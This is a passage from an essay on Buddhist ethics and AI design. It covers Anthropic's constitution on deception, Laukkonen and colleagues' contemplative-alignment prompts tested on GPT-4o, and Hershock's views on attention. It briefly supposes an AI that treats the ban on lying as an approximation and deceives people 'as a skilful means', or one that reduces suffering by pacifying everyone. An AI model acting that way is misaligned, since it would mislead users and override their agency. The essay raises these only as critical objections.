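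The Buddha's guarantee to Nanda would be deceptive by the constitution's standard, even if its verb has an innocent second meaning. But the constitution allows skilful means that involve no deception. In one of Anthropic's examples, a pet has died of an illness that a vet could have treated earlier, and its owner asks whether they could have done anything differently. Claude shouldn't claim that nothing could have been done, but it can point out that things are clearer in hindsight and that the owner's grief reflects how much they cared. Choosing which truths to emphasise is risky, since the constitution also forbids misleading emphasis, but here the owner ends up believing nothing false.

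An AI can also offer an illusion openly. Ruth could ask it to play her sister for twenty minutes so that she can practise an apology before ringing her real sister. This resembles the conjured city, except that Ruth knows from the start that it is an illusion. The rehearsal ends when she makes the call, and she isn't likely to crave another.

### Buddhist proposals for the AI itself

Some researchers want to use Buddhist ideas to shape the AI's own reasoning rather than to protect its users. In *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025) argue that rules imposed from outside will fail once AI systems become much more capable than people. They propose building four principles into the AI. Mindfulness means the system monitors its own processes and notices when it has picked up a goal nobody gave it. Emptiness means it treats every goal and belief as an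 approximation that depends on context. Non-duality means it doesn't draw a sharp line between itself and others, and boundless care means it cares equally about the flourishing of all beings.

Laukkonen and colleagues wrote prompts based on these principles and gave them to GPT-4o. They report that the model did better with these prompts, especially those that combined several principles, on AILuminate, a benchmark of how safely chatbots respond to hazardous requests.

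This was a pilot test on a model that OpenAI has since replaced. A prompt also changes much less than the built-in "world model" that the researchers hope for, because the next user can write a different one. To find out whether the Buddhist content made the difference, one would have to compare the Buddhist prompt with prompts of the same length from other ethical traditions, or with a plain request to think carefully about harm. The benchmark measures the safety of answers to dangerous questions, while B's trouble came from weeks of conversations that were probably harmless individually. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the result about whether such an AI would keep either rule.

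An AI that treated every goal as an approximation would be less likely to mistake B's mood score for his well-being. But it might also treat the ban on lying as an approximation, and then deceive people as a skilful means without the safeguards. Boundless care could go wrong too. Laukkonen and colleagues say that it motivates the universal reduction of suffering, and an AI could reduce a great deal of suffering by pacifying everyone. They could answer that care aims at flourishing, which pacified people don't have. That seems right, but the AI would then need an account of flourishing, and Buddhists don't agree on one.

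Laukkonen and colleagues also suggest that an AI that understood interdependence would naturally treat others' well-being as part of its own. Goodman remarks that professing the doctrine of no-self doesn't stop people from being selfish. The same concern applies to AI, since a language model can generate text professing almost anything.

Hershock pays more attention to what AI does to its users. He thinks it isn't enough for an AI to give people what they want, because their wants conflict and the AI amplifies them, like a "wish-fulfilling mirror". He asks designers to support intelligent human practices instead of replacing them with smart services, and to foster concentration instead of distraction. He also wants technology to promote freedom of attention and of intention, and to create conditions in which people can get better at appreciating others and contributing to their lives.

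The request about human practices is close to the contact-and-agency rule, although Hershock reaches it from Buddhist premises. He thinks attention takes effort to train, so a service that saves people every effort also deprives them of the training. This gives a Buddhist a reason to object to the AI writing Ruth's novel for her, even if she doesn't crave the result, but not to her using a dishwasher, unless she washes dishes as part of Zen practice.

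His essay sets out aims, but he doesn't explain how to measure freedom of attention. A designer could begin with a simple test. The companion reminds Ruth that she meant to stop, in the middle of an enjoyable conversation and at a time she chose in advance. The designer then records how often she stops and whether stopping becomes easier or harder over several months. Someone who thinks Buddhism is false could still want to know this about herself.
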